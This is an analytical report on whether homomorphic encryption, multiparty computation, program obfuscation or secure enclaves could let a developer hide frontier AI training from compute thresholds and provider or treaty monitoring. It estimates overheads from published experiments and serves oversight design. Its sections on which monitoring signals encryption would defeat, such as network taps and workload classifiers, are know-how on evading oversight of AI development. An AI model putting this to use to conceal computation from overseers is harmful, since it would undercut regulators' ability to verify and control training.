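# Could encrypted or obfuscated computation hide frontier AI training from compute-based oversight?

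## What compute-based oversight observes and what encryption could remove

Compute-based oversight regulates advanced AI through the computing power that developers use. Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps, mostly multiplications and additions, on specialised chips. Each step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and lawmakers can base rules on a training run's total. A developer whose model exceeds a set total must meet reporting, testing or publication requirements, and some proposals would bar the developer from training the model at all. Inspectors can also check for computation on that scale, because it uses machines that somebody has to buy, house and power.

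To protect customers' secrets, cryptographers and chipmakers have developed ways to compute on data that the machine's owner cannot read. A developer might be able to use the same methods to carry out a frontier training run (the training of a model at or near the largest scale of its time) that no outsider could read. How much this would weaken oversight depends on how much oversight relies on reading the computation, and most published oversight schemes rely on that very little.

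### Why frontier training is visible

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, gives the usual case for watching compute rather than data or algorithms. Frontier training needs a great deal of compute, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are physical, so an overseer can find them more easily than a file. Governments can withhold chips, whereas anyone can copy data and code. Inspectors can measure a cluster's speed, memory and connections. Few firms supply the hardware, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

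*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the leading model, for 90 days, if the chips averaged 34 per cent of their peak speed. The chips must also pool their results at each training step, which is known as collective communication and requires fast links within and between the computers that house them. Computers draw far more electricity when working than when idle, so the run also noticeably raises power use for as long as it lasts.

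This footprint does not depend on anyone being able to read the program. Encryption cannot shrink it, because every technique for protecting a computation adds work. A protected run therefore uses at least as many chips, for at least as long, as the same run unprotected.

### The thresholds and their status

A compute threshold is the number of FLOP above which a model or training run falls under a rule. The European Union's is 10^25. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 51*), a general-purpose model whose cumulative training computation exceeds that figure is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which places it in the category of systemic risk. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on such models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or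 €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The threshold dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained models of that size. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California adopted the same threshold in SB 53, which was signed on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The law applies to broadly capable models, and the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning,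 according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that a state department must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same 10^26 threshold and counts compute in the same inclusive way. Its penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The governor signed the final text in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, which is also the deadline for large developers to register, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law,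 which is expected to start in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

These laws place their duties on the developer, who also counts the FLOP. Checking that count against someone else's records is still mostly a proposal.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a much lower threshold in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their treaty, led by the United States and China, would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP upwards. Several existing models already exceed 10^24 FLOP, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which they put at about 4 × 10^24.

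How easily training could be hidden depends a good deal on the compute threshold. If 10^26 FLOP takes 60,000 H100s for 90 days, then on the same assumptions 10^25 takes 6,000 and 10^24 takes 600. Scher and colleagues price sixteen H100s at about $500,000, so the largest of these clusters would cost nearly $1.9 billion and the smallest about $19 million. A 600-chip cluster is far less conspicuous, and a developer could multiply its workload several times before it looked like a frontier site. The proposed treaty addresses this by forbidding more than sixteen H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about nine years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

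### What a compute provider can hold

Most published work on checks starts with the compute provider, a company that rents out chips, usually a cloud company. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into total operations. Heim and colleagues later used privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers, large and small, to sort the information a provider can hold into five kinds. The first three columns of the table below follow their account, and the last column marks which kinds the protective techniques aim to hide.

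| Kind of information | Examples | Can the customer alter it? | Does encryption aim to hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, payment details, IP addresses | Much of it, with false details | No |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Only with great difficulty, if at all | No |
| Cluster-level signals | Electricity use, volume of traffic between computers | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance | No, though it can hide what the traffic contains |
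| Node-level signals | How busy each chip and its memory are | To some extent, probably at a cost in performance | In part, under some techniques |
| Code and data | The program, the training data, the settings | Providers do not normally inspect it | Yes |

In the node-level row, a node is a single computer in the cluster, often with several AI chips inside. Providers can use privileged software on the machine to measure how hard those chips are working, and some already do. A technique that blocks the provider's software from the customer's part of the machine may also remove some of those readings, even though it wasn't designed to hide them.

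Customers' code and data are the only information in the table that every technique is designed to protect. The provider loses less than one might expect when they are hidden, because cloud companies already promise not to look at them without permission, except to keep the service running or when the law compels it. Heim and colleagues designed their scheme around that promise, and thought the other four kinds of information would probably be enough to recognise a large training run and estimate its size.

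Today a cloud provider could, in exceptional cases, open a customer's workload under a court order. If only the customer holds the encryption key, an order served on the provider would not give access to it. Heim and colleagues see this as an advantage in one setting, because it would protect a customer from a foreign government that pressured the cloud provider. But it would also remove an overseer's last resort in a disputed case.

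### Estimating the amount of compute, and identifying its use

Two kinds of analysis turn a provider's records into evidence about training. Compute accounting is the estimation of how much computation a customer or site has used, whatever it was for. In its simplest form it multiplies four numbers:

total FLOP ≈ number of chips × peak speed of each chip × time in use × average utilisation

Heim and colleagues describe a theoretical compute budget, which a provider calculates from the number of chips and hours in billing records, the chip speed in the manufacturer's specifications, and an assumed utilisation rate. An empirical estimate replaces the assumption with measurements, such as on-chip counts of instructions run, the flow of data to and from memory, or electricity use. Electricity use gives the roughest estimate because power does not rise in step with performance, and the analyst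 has to calibrate for each type of chip.

Accounting gives an upper bound, because no single run on a provider's machines can have used more operations than the customer used there in total. If that total is below the threshold, the customer cannot have crossed it at that provider, even if the workload was encrypted. But the bound covers only one provider at a time, and California and New York count fine-tuning that a developer may have done elsewhere. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total, and to share information with one another so that they can detect a run split among several of them. An encrypted workload also performs many more operations than the training inside it, so the law has to specify which of the two totals counts.

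A total above the threshold is much less conclusive, because the customer might have trained one very large model, trained a hundred small ones, or only served an existing model to millions of users. Workload classification uses outside signals to judge whether chips are training a model, running one, or doing something else. The simplest version looks only at what the customer has rented, since few customers want tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network for months unless they plan to train a model. More detailed versions look for signs of a large training run. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected such a run to compute at a steady pace across all its chips, show regular patterns of communication between them, and exchange little data with the internet.

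Classifiers trained on such signals have reached 95 per cent accuracy in academic tests, though on workloads that nobody was trying to disguise. A 5 per cent error rate may still be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. So in the procedure that Heim and colleagues sketch, the provider also asks the customer to declare what the chips are for, compares the declaration with the signals, and investigates further where the two disagree or the classifier is unsure.

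Encryption therefore affects accounting less than classification. Accounting requires almost no information about what the chips are doing, while classification has to infer it from signals that a protected computation may distort. Encryption hinders the follow-up most, because when a customer denies training a model, overseers can no longer check by inspecting the program.

Some possible rules go beyond both analyses. For example, a regulator might want to know which dataset a developer used or whether a particular safety test took place. Heim and colleagues call this detailed workload verification, and a provider cannot do it today without seeing customers' code or data. Plain encryption would continue to prevent it, but a secure enclave, one of the protective techniques, might allow it by letting a customer prove a single fact about a run without revealing anything else.

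### Tenants and operators

The discussion so far has assumed that the party with something to hide is a tenant, a customer who runs work on a compute provider's chips. Techniques for protected computation were built to let customers use machines that someone else owns and might look inside. Encryption therefore limits what the provider can see of the tenant's work, but the provider still has the building, the meters, the network switches and the billing records.

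The other case involves an operator, who controls the data centre and its software, and a verifier, an outside party that checks what the chips are doing. The operator might be a state under a treaty or a company that trains on its own hardware. This case matters because, according to Heim and colleagues, the most advanced AI research took place at, or in partnership with, the largest data centre owners. They wanted their rules to cover firms that in effect supply compute to themselves.

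Much of the reasoning about tenants reverses when the verifier is overseeing the operator itself. Billing records are the firmest evidence against a tenant, but an operator writes its own. Readings from its network and chips have the same weakness, unless the verifier installed the instruments or has some other reason to trust them. Encryption matters less, because the verifier never had the code or data in readable form. The operator can withhold them by refusing to hand them over, without the overhead of homomorphic encryption.

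*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers the most detailed treatment of the operator case. It considers rules on the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, and assumes a state determined to conceal violations. The verifier has to establish that the declared uses of chips are accurate and comply with the rules, that known data centres have no large undeclared uses, and that no hidden data centres exist. Known data centres are checked by "compute accounting", in which the declared work has to add up to what the chips could have done. The paper describes six layers of evidence: security features on the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

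Encryption affects these layers differently. The last three depend on people, and an engineer can know about a secret run even if its data is encrypted. Power sensors do not read content. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes the same point about power meters and bandwidth monitors that inspectors could fit to existing hardware: they can provide trustworthy measurements of power and bandwidth, but no assurance about what happens inside the computation. Network taps are more vulnerable to encryption. In the version that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier's equipment compares the intercepted data with the declared workload, which presumably requires the equipment to read the data. An operator who encrypted the traffic and kept the keys would prevent that comparison, so an agreement that relied on taps would need terms on encryption.

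Baker and colleagues also warn that operators will probably be able to get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. This weakness exists even without encryption, so the question in the operator case is how much further encrypted training would weaken oversight.

### Four techniques and three tests

Four techniques could, in principle, protect a training run. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a machine compute on data without decrypting it, so the machine's owner sees only encrypted inputs and results. Multiparty computation (MPC) splits data among several parties, who compute on it together without any of them seeing the whole. Program obfuscation rewrites a program so that it gives the same outputs but hides how it works. A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area of a processor whose contents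 the machine's operator cannot read. Using one is called confidential computing.

Unlike the other three, the enclave relies on the chip's design for its secrecy, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board cautions is unlikely to hold against every state-level attacker. Also unlike them, it can produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the software it has loaded. A customer could therefore use an enclave to keep a cloud company out and still show a regulator what is running, which is why Baker and colleagues include confidential computing in their on-chip layer.

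Three tests determine whether any of the four could defeat oversight. One is the overhead factor, which is the time or resources a protected computation takes divided by what the same computation takes unprotected on comparable hardware. A factor of 1.1 would add only 10% to the chips or time a training run needs. A factor of 10,000 would turn the 60,000 chips of a 10^26 run into 600 million, or stretch the 90 days to about 2,500 years.

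Another test is what the technique hides, and from whom. Hiding the training data from a cloud company does little harm to an oversight scheme that never used it, but blocking the node-level readings that a classifier needs could do a lot. The last test is what the overseer can still observe: the chips and hours used, the electricity consumed, the volume and timing of traffic, and any statement the hardware can sign. A technique threatens oversight only if it is practical for a developer at frontier scale and the remaining evidence is not enough for the overseer. A technique can easily meet only one of these conditions.

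## Training under fully homomorphic encryption

Under fully homomorphic encryption, a compute provider's machines could train on encrypted data and return an encrypted model that only the customer can decrypt. The method works, but researchers have so far used it only on very small models. Encrypted training seems to take between ten thousand and a million times as long as ordinary training on similar hardware.

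### Computing on numbers the machine cannot read

Current schemes hide each number under a random mask and a little noise. Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025), in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*, write a ciphertext as a pair (a, b), where a is random and

b = a × s + e + Δ × m

Here m is the number to hide, s is the secret key, e is a small random error and Δ is a scaling factor. Whoever holds s can recover m by subtracting a × s from b and rounding away the error, but b looks like noise to anyone else.

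In a simplified example, the key is 7 and the scaling factor is 100. (Real keys are long strings of numbers, and real arithmetic wraps around at a very large number called the modulus.) To encrypt 4, the customer picks a random a, say 20, and an error, say 3, and computes b = 20 × 7 + 3 + 4 × 100 = 543. The ciphertext is the pair (20, 543). Encrypting 3 with a = 30 and an error of 2 gives (30, 512). The server can add the two pairs without the key, which gives (50, 1055). The customer then subtracts 50 × 7 from 1055 to get 705, which rounds to 7 hundreds, so the decrypted sum is 7. The error has grown to 5, and once it passes 50, rounding will give a wrong number. The server can also multiply two ciphertexts, but this takes many more steps and the error grows much faster.

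Training a neural network is mostly addition and multiplication, so the server can carry out a whole training step this way. The customer encrypts the examples, the correct answers and the starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and sends them with a public key that allows computation but not decryption. The server multiplies the examples by the weights and adds up the results, layer by layer.

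Neural networks apply an activation function between layers, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Additions and multiplications can only produce polynomials, so programmers replace the activation function with a polynomial that approximates it. *ReBoot* (Pirillo and Colombo, 2026) uses x² + x. Language models also use the softmax function, which needs exponentials, a division and a maximum, and is much harder to approximate.

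A polynomial approximates a function well only over a limited range of inputs. In *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2026) approximated a square root on the range from 0 to 10, and one of their training runs diverged after 10 iterations. In ordinary training, an engineer would notice the values growing out of control and adjust the settings, but a server working on encrypted data cannot detect this. Zhou and colleagues worked out settings that keep every input inside the range, but their convergence proofs cover only smooth, convex problems, which excludes general neural networks.

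The server then compares the outputs with the encrypted answers, works backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change, and updates the weights. By this point the ciphertexts can undergo few further multiplications, so the server refreshes them by bootstrapping, a technique Craig Gentry introduced in 2009. The server runs the scheme's own decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the key, and obtains a fresh ciphertext of the same number. Training can then continue for as many steps as the customer wants. At the end the server returns the encrypted weights, and the customer decrypts them.

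*Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) estimates that bootstrapping takes more than 100 times as much computation as a multiplication, and Pirillo and Colombo found that it can account for 86 per cent of the total running time.

### CKKS and TFHE

Most of the experiments use one of two schemes, which make opposite trade-offs. CKKS (Cheon-Kim-Kim-Song) treats the error like rounding error, so its results are approximate. It packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and applies the same operation to all of them at once. Each multiplication uses up one of a fixed number of levels, and bootstrapping restores them.

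Packing is less efficient when a program has to combine numbers within the same ciphertext, as in any matrix multiplication. The server must then rotate the contents, and each rotation requires a computationally intensive change of key. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2026) attributes more than half the computation in running an encrypted network to rotations.

TFHE encrypts small values, such as single bits or short integers, one at a time. Its bootstrapping can apply a look-up table while refreshing the ciphertext, so it can compute comparisons and activation functions exactly. But without packing, the server has to process every number separately.

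Nicoletti, Pittorino and colleagues, in *Training TFHE-Based Neural Networks with Approximated Floating-Point Arithmetic*, timed encrypted arithmetic on an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU. One multiplication of two 32-bit numbers took 0.25 seconds and one addition 0.96 seconds. The addition is slower because the server has to align the two numbers' exponents while they are encrypted. The multiplication uses a faster approximation that can be off by about 7 per cent, which the networks mostly tolerated.

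### How large the data becomes

The size of a CKKS ciphertext depends on two settings, the ring degree and the modulus. A ciphertext consists of two polynomials. The ring degree is the number of coefficients in each, and the modulus sets how many bits each coefficient takes. With a ring degree of 65,536 and a 1,500-bit modulus, the size is

2 × 65,536 × 1,500 bits ≈ 197 million bits ≈ 25 MB.

That ciphertext holds up to 32,768 numbers, half the ring degree, so each number takes about 750 bytes. Ordinary training typically stores a number in 2 bytes, so the encrypted version is about 375 times as large. A ciphertext shrinks as the server uses up its levels, and some experiments use a smaller modulus. *Privacy-Preserving CNN Training with Transfer Learning* (Chiang, 2025) used the same ring degree with a 990-bit modulus, or about 500 bytes per number. But a developer cannot save space by combining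 a large modulus with a small ring degree, because that combination is easier to break.

TFHE needs far more space. In Nicoletti and colleagues' system, a single encrypted 32-bit number takes 263,440 bytes instead of 4, or 1,556 bytes when compressed for sending. Even compressed, the encrypted MNIST training set, a standard collection of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits, takes 73 GB, against about 47 MB unencrypted.

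### What researchers have trained

Nicoletti and colleagues trained two networks entirely under TFHE, one with 87 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers) and one with 109. They trained each network on 50 images of 16 by 16 pixels, going through the set three times. Training took about ten hours for the smaller network and about thirty for the larger.

For larger networks, they ran the same arithmetic unencrypted, after checking that the two versions produced identical weights, and calculated how long the encrypted version would have taken. A network with 159,000 parameters would take about 18,000 years to train on their GPU. ResNet-20, an image classifier that is very small by current standards, with 273,000 parameters, would take about 24 million years. They conclude that fully encrypted training of these deeper networks is beyond current hardware.

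Packing makes training much faster. *HE-SecureNet* (Schneider, Wang and Yalame, 2025) handles the matrix arithmetic in CKKS and switches to another scheme for the activation functions. Nicoletti and colleagues ran this system for one epoch (a full pass through the data) on their own machine, with a network of 118,000 parameters. They estimated that 25 epochs on MNIST would take 6,744 minutes, or nearly five days. Their own TFHE method would take more than a million times as long on the same task.

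HE-SecureNet, though, has only 119 bits of security instead of the usual 128, and its CKKS part does not use bootstrapping. Its timing is also uncertain. Its developers reported about 115 minutes for this network, while the rerun suggests almost 60 times as long. Nicoletti and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in hardware.

Pirillo and Colombo used only CKKS, with bootstrapping, so their method can in principle run for any number of steps. They split the network into blocks that each learn from their own error signal, which shortens the chain of multiplications. One training iteration took between 190 and 630 seconds on two server processors. They trained a network with three hidden layers under encryption for about 400 iterations on MNIST, and its accuracy matched that of an unencrypted copy, but their final accuracy figures come from unencrypted runs.

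Zhou and colleagues trained a single-layer model, the simplest kind, to tell handwritten 3s from 8s. At 128-bit security, each iteration on about 100 images took 350 seconds on 50 processor threads. Chiang presents a four-layer network but reports only one result, from two iterations on 128 images, because the method did not use bootstrapping and ran out of levels. Chiang calls the resulting model logistic regression, so the result is weak evidence that the four-layer network trains at all.

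| Study | Model and data | Hardware | Time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicoletti and colleagues | 87 parameters; 50 digit images, 3 epochs | A40 GPU | 604 minutes | 92.5% |
| Nicoletti and colleagues | 109 parameters (convolutional); same data | A40 GPU | 1,774 minutes | 96.0% |
| Schneider and colleagues | 118,000 parameters; MNIST | 64-core processor | About 115 minutes (rerun elsewhere: 6,744, projected) | 97.8% |
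| Pirillo and Colombo | One to three hidden layers; MNIST | Two 24-core processors | 190–630 seconds per iteration (one and two layers) | 94.6–96.8%, from unencrypted runs |
| Zhou and colleagues | Single layer; MNIST, 3 against 8 | Server processor, 50 threads | 350 seconds per iteration | 94.0% |
| Chiang | Described as four layers; 128 MNIST images | Two 16-core processors | 2 iterations, about 11 minutes each | 21.5% |

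Guessing at random among the ten digits would be right about 10 per cent of the time, so Chiang's result is only a little better than chance. The other results show that encryption need not damage learning. Where researchers compared an encrypted run with an unencrypted copy, the two agreed closely or exactly. The difficulty is speed, which is already a severe problem for models that a laptop could train unencrypted in seconds.

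### Fine-tuning language models

Two groups have tried training language models under fully homomorphic encryption, and both made the task easier by starting from a model already trained without encryption. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added weights. The frozen weights can stay unencrypted, and multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one takes much less computation than multiplying two encrypted numbers.

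Rho and colleagues fine-tuned a two-layer version of BERT, an early language model, on eight Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics cards. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and replaced softmax with a simpler function, cutting that operation's time from 9.0 to 1.4 seconds. A training step on a text of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) took 61 seconds on a single card. Without LoRA and the simpler function, it would have taken 424 seconds, more than half of it to update the weights. One pass through the training data for the largest of their six language tasks took 202 hours. The encrypted model's average score across the tasks was 0.66, against 0.71 for full fine-tuning without encryption.

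Frery and colleagues worked with a more recent model, the roughly billion-parameter Llama-3.2-1B, and encrypted only part of the computation. The server multiplies encrypted data by the public weights. After each multiplication, the customer decrypts the result, applies the activation function and the LoRA weights, encrypts the output and sends it back. One training step on 16 tokens took 57 minutes and 38 seconds on a laptop GPU, or about 216 seconds per token. At that rate, a million tokens would take almost seven years, and developers train large language models on trillions. Frery and colleagues point out that many servers could share the work, but they regard fully encrypted training as too computationally demanding at present for large language models.

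Despite their paper's title, Njungle and colleagues tested only inference, which means running a finished model, and left training to future work. Their system classified images with an encrypted ResNet-20 in 8.86 seconds each, in batches of 512, using 99 GB of memory on a 32-core server. Training needs a forward pass like this for every image, plus a backward pass that takes more computation. At this speed, the forward passes alone would take about five days for one epoch on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

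### Estimating the overhead factor

These researchers mostly compare their encrypted code with other encrypted code, so the overhead factor has to come from an estimate of how long the same work would take unencrypted.

A reasonable rule is that training takes six operations per weight for each token or image: one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and about twice that in the backward pass. Rho and colleagues' model has about 12 million weights in its two layers, so a step on 128 tokens needs roughly 9 billion operations. An RTX 4090 peaks at about 83 trillion operations per second. At 34 per cent of that, the utilisation Heim and colleagues assumed for a frontier run, it would do the step unencrypted in about a third of a millisecond. The encrypted step took 61 seconds, about 190,000 times as long.

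The other rows below use the same method. Frery and colleagues report the speed of ordinary matrix multiplication on the same laptop GPU (about 3.2 trillion operations per second), so their row needs no assumption about utilisation.

| Encrypted computation | Hardware | Encrypted time | Estimated ordinary time | Overhead factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA step, customer decrypts between layers (Frery and colleagues) | RTX 4060 laptop GPU | 3,458 seconds | 0.03 seconds | About 100,000 |
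| LoRA step, no decryption on the way (Rho and colleagues) | RTX 4090 | 61 seconds | 0.3 milliseconds | About 200,000 |
| Step that updates every weight (Rho and colleagues) | RTX 4090 | 424 seconds | 0.3 milliseconds | About 1.3 million |
| 25 epochs on MNIST, developers' timing (Schneider and colleagues) | 64-core processor | 115 minutes | 0.5 seconds | About 13,000 |
| 25 epochs on MNIST, rerun (Nicoletti and colleagues) | 24-core processor | 6,744 minutes | 1 second | About 400,000 |
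| One multiplication and addition in TFHE (Nicoletti and colleagues) | A40 GPU | 1.2 seconds | 0.16 trillionths of a second | About 8 trillion |

Training under packed schemes is therefore plausibly 10,000 to 1 million times slower, with most estimates above 100,000. TFHE is many orders of magnitude slower for this kind of work. Each estimate could be off by several times, mainly because small models rarely use a processor as efficiently as a frontier run does. The unencrypted run would then be slower than assumed, and the true slowdown from encryption smaller.

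The third row is closest to training a model from scratch, where every weight changes and must stay encrypted. Its factor would fall to around 500,000 with larger batches, because the server updates the weights only once per batch. The lowest figure, 13,000, comes from a system with weaker security and limited bootstrapping, and the rerun did not reproduce it.

Small experiments may also overstate the overhead for larger models. A ciphertext with 32,768 places takes the same time to process whether a network fills all of them or a few dozen. Pirillo and Colombo found that the time per iteration barely changed as they widened the layers, until the layers no longer fitted in one ciphertext. Once the ciphertexts are full, adding weights requires more ciphertexts, and the overhead no longer falls for this reason. The range therefore relies more on the language model experiments than on the smallest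 networks.

At a factor of 100,000, the 90-day frontier run of the previous section would take about 25,000 years on the same chips.

### Faster code and faster chips

Papers on encrypted computation often report large speed-ups, and an overseer needs to check what each is measured against. The gains below are all relative to other encrypted computation rather than unencrypted computation. Pirillo and Colombo report training up to 8.8 times faster than earlier TFHE systems. Schneider and colleagues report a fivefold gain over two existing encryption libraries, and Rho and colleagues report a sevenfold gain over their own encrypted model before modification. Zhou and colleagues report a fivefold gain over an encrypted version of a standard privacy method. Njungle and colleagues report a system 1.8 times faster than the best earlier batch system, with about a quarter of the memory.

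GPUs speed up encrypted computation less than they speed up ordinary AI. Nicoletti and colleagues made multiplication 7 times faster and division 96 times faster than earlier exact TFHE code, but the earlier code could not use a GPU. Their own code ran a multiplication followed by an addition about four times as fast on a GPU as on a 24-core CPU. One reason GPUs help less is that AI chips are built for low-precision floating-point numbers, whereas encryption schemes need exact arithmetic on large integers. Frery and colleagues' integer routine ran at about a quarter of the speed of the standard floating-point routine on the same GPU.

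Custom chips could close part of this gap, and several companies and research groups are developing them. Nicoletti and colleagues expect such chips, together with faster bootstrapping, to reduce their projected times. Claims that a chip speeds up encrypted computing a thousandfold usually compare it with an ordinary server processor running encrypted code, and the gain over a GPU running encrypted code would be smaller. Even if a custom chip ran encrypted training 1,000 times as fast as today's GPUs, a 100,000-fold slowdown would only fall to 100-fold. The developer would also have to order many of these chips, which would itself attract attention.

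Recent speedups are a serious argument that the gains will continue. In the results that Njungle and colleagues collected, the time to classify one image with an encrypted ResNet-20 fell from 2,271 seconds in 2022 to 255 seconds in 2023. With batches it fell to 15.8 seconds in 2024, and their own system brought it to 8.9. That is a 250-fold improvement in four years. If that pace continued, a 100,000-fold overhead would disappear in a little over eight years.

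The improvement probably won't continue at the same pace. Much of it came from packing ciphertexts more fully, which a developer can do only once. *FHEON*, the software that Njungle and colleagues built on, still needs 403 seconds to classify a single image on a consumer processor. The latest improvement, from 15.8 to 8.9 seconds, was much smaller than the earlier ones. Better general-purpose chips don't reduce the slowdown relative to ordinary training, because they speed up ordinary training as well.

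The speed-ups also don't account for most of what makes frontier training difficult. The largest models in the table of training experiments have a little over 100,000 parameters. Training one of them takes about 10^12 operations, a ten-trillionth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Nobody has published an encrypted training run near the scale that requires thousands of chips to work together.

Memory would become a bottleneck at that scale. A trillion weights take 2 TB in ordinary training. At 750 bytes per number, the encrypted weights would take 750 TB, before counting the intermediate results and the keys for rotation and bootstrapping. Faster arithmetic would not help much if the chips spent their time moving ciphertexts in and out of memory.

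Encryption would also add to the communication between chips. At each step of a large run, the chips add up their proposed changes to the weights. They could still do this under encryption, since addition is the encrypted operation that takes the least compute. But every number they exchange would be hundreds of times larger, and the links between chips already limit ordinary training.

### What the provider would still learn

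Even if the overhead fell dramatically, this kind of encryption would hide the data and the weights from a compute provider but not the program, which the server needs in readable form to run. Nicoletti and colleagues report that their protocol reveals the network's architecture to the server, including the type and size of each layer, along with the number of training steps and epochs. They describe this as standard for machine learning under homomorphic encryption. A provider running the program for a customer would therefore know that it was training a model, and roughly how much computation the training involved.

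A tenant could instead rent machines and run the encrypted program on them. The provider would then see only billing records and hardware signals. Frery and colleagues note that the number and timing of operations can still leak information.

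## Multiparty computation and program obfuscation

Homomorphic encryption lets a single machine do all the work, but it requires far more arithmetic. Multiparty computation splits the work between two or more machines, each holding random-looking fragments of the data. This takes much less arithmetic, but the machines have to exchange messages throughout. Researchers have trained larger networks this way than with homomorphic encryption, at slowdowns of roughly a hundred to twenty thousand times. The secrecy depends on who controls the machines, which makes the method less useful to a developer hiding training from an overseer. Program obfuscation would hide the program as well as the data, but nobody has trained a neural network with it.

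### Computing on shares

Most systems for private training use additive secret sharing. Suppose two parties do arithmetic that wraps around at 101, so that 101 counts as 0 and 102 as 1. To share the number 7, its owner picks a random number, say 60, for one party and gives 48 to the other, because 60 + 48 = 108, which wraps around to 7. Neither party can learn anything about the number from its own share, since 60 could be a share of any number from 0 to 100, depending on the other share. The owner of a second number, 5, shares it as 90 and 16.

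The parties can add the two secrets without exchanging messages. The first party adds 60 and 90 to get 150, which wraps around to 49, and the second adds 48 and 16 to get 64. Their results sum to 113, which wraps around to 12, the sum of the secrets 7 and 5.

Multiplication is harder, because the product of 60 + 48 and 90 + 16 includes terms such as 60 × 16, and no party holds both of those numbers. Knott, Sengupta and colleagues (2021), in *CrypTen*, describe the usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991. A dealer picks two random numbers, a and b, multiplies them to get c, and gives each party a share of all three. Here a = 3, b = 4 and c = 12. With x = 7 and y = 5, the parties subtract their shares and publish the results, which reveals that x − a = 4 and y − b = 1. These differences give nothing away as long as a and b stay secret and the parties use them only once. The product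 is then

x × y = c + (x − a) × b + (y − b) × a + (x − a) × (y − b) = 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35.

Neither party sees any term on the right except the last. If the dealer shared a as 50 and 54, b as 20 and 85, and c as 70 and 43, the first party computes 70 + 4 × 20 + 1 × 50 + 4 = 204, which wraps around to 2. The second computes 43 + 4 × 85 + 1 × 54 = 437, which wraps around to 33. Only one of them adds the final 4. They now hold shares of 35 and can go on to the next operation.

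### Why training needs so much traffic

Each party had to send two numbers for that one multiplication, which would be 16 bytes with the 64-bit numbers that real systems use. Matrix multiplication needs less traffic per multiplication, because the parties can mask each matrix once and reuse the masked matrix for every multiplication it is involved in. Traffic then depends on the size of the matrices. It is still large when the weights are secret, because they change at every step and have to be masked and sent again. For a model with a trillion weights, each party would send 8 TB per step just to publish the masked weights.

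Non-linear functions are usually the larger problem. To set negative numbers to zero, the parties must compute whether a shared number is negative, and neither share reveals this. In Knott and colleagues' software, the parties convert the shares into shares of individual bits, compute the sign bit, and convert it back. The software approximates softmax with long chains of multiplications.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeilTune*, measured the traffic between two parties fine-tuning a language model. GELU (the model's activation function) and softmax accounted for 71 per cent of the traffic in a training step, and matrix products for about 3 per cent. The matrix share was low because the original weights were public, and multiplying a secret number by a public one needs no messages.

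Many of these messages also must wait for earlier ones. Xie and colleagues counted 1,208 successive rounds in a training step, excluding the weight update. Both the delay and the limited capacity of a slow connection therefore lengthen training. Their step took about a minute on a fast local network and eleven minutes on a simulated long-distance one. But the number of rounds does not depend on how many examples the parties process together, so in a large run the volume of data would matter more than the delay.

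Every party also repeats the matrix arithmetic on its own shares, so two parties need at least twice the chips. This arithmetic is also slower because secret sharing, like homomorphic encryption, works on large integers. Knott and colleagues split each 64-bit integer into pieces and needed 6 to 10 floating-point multiplications in place of one. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of parties, according to *Spin* (2024), which describes a GPU system for secure computation.

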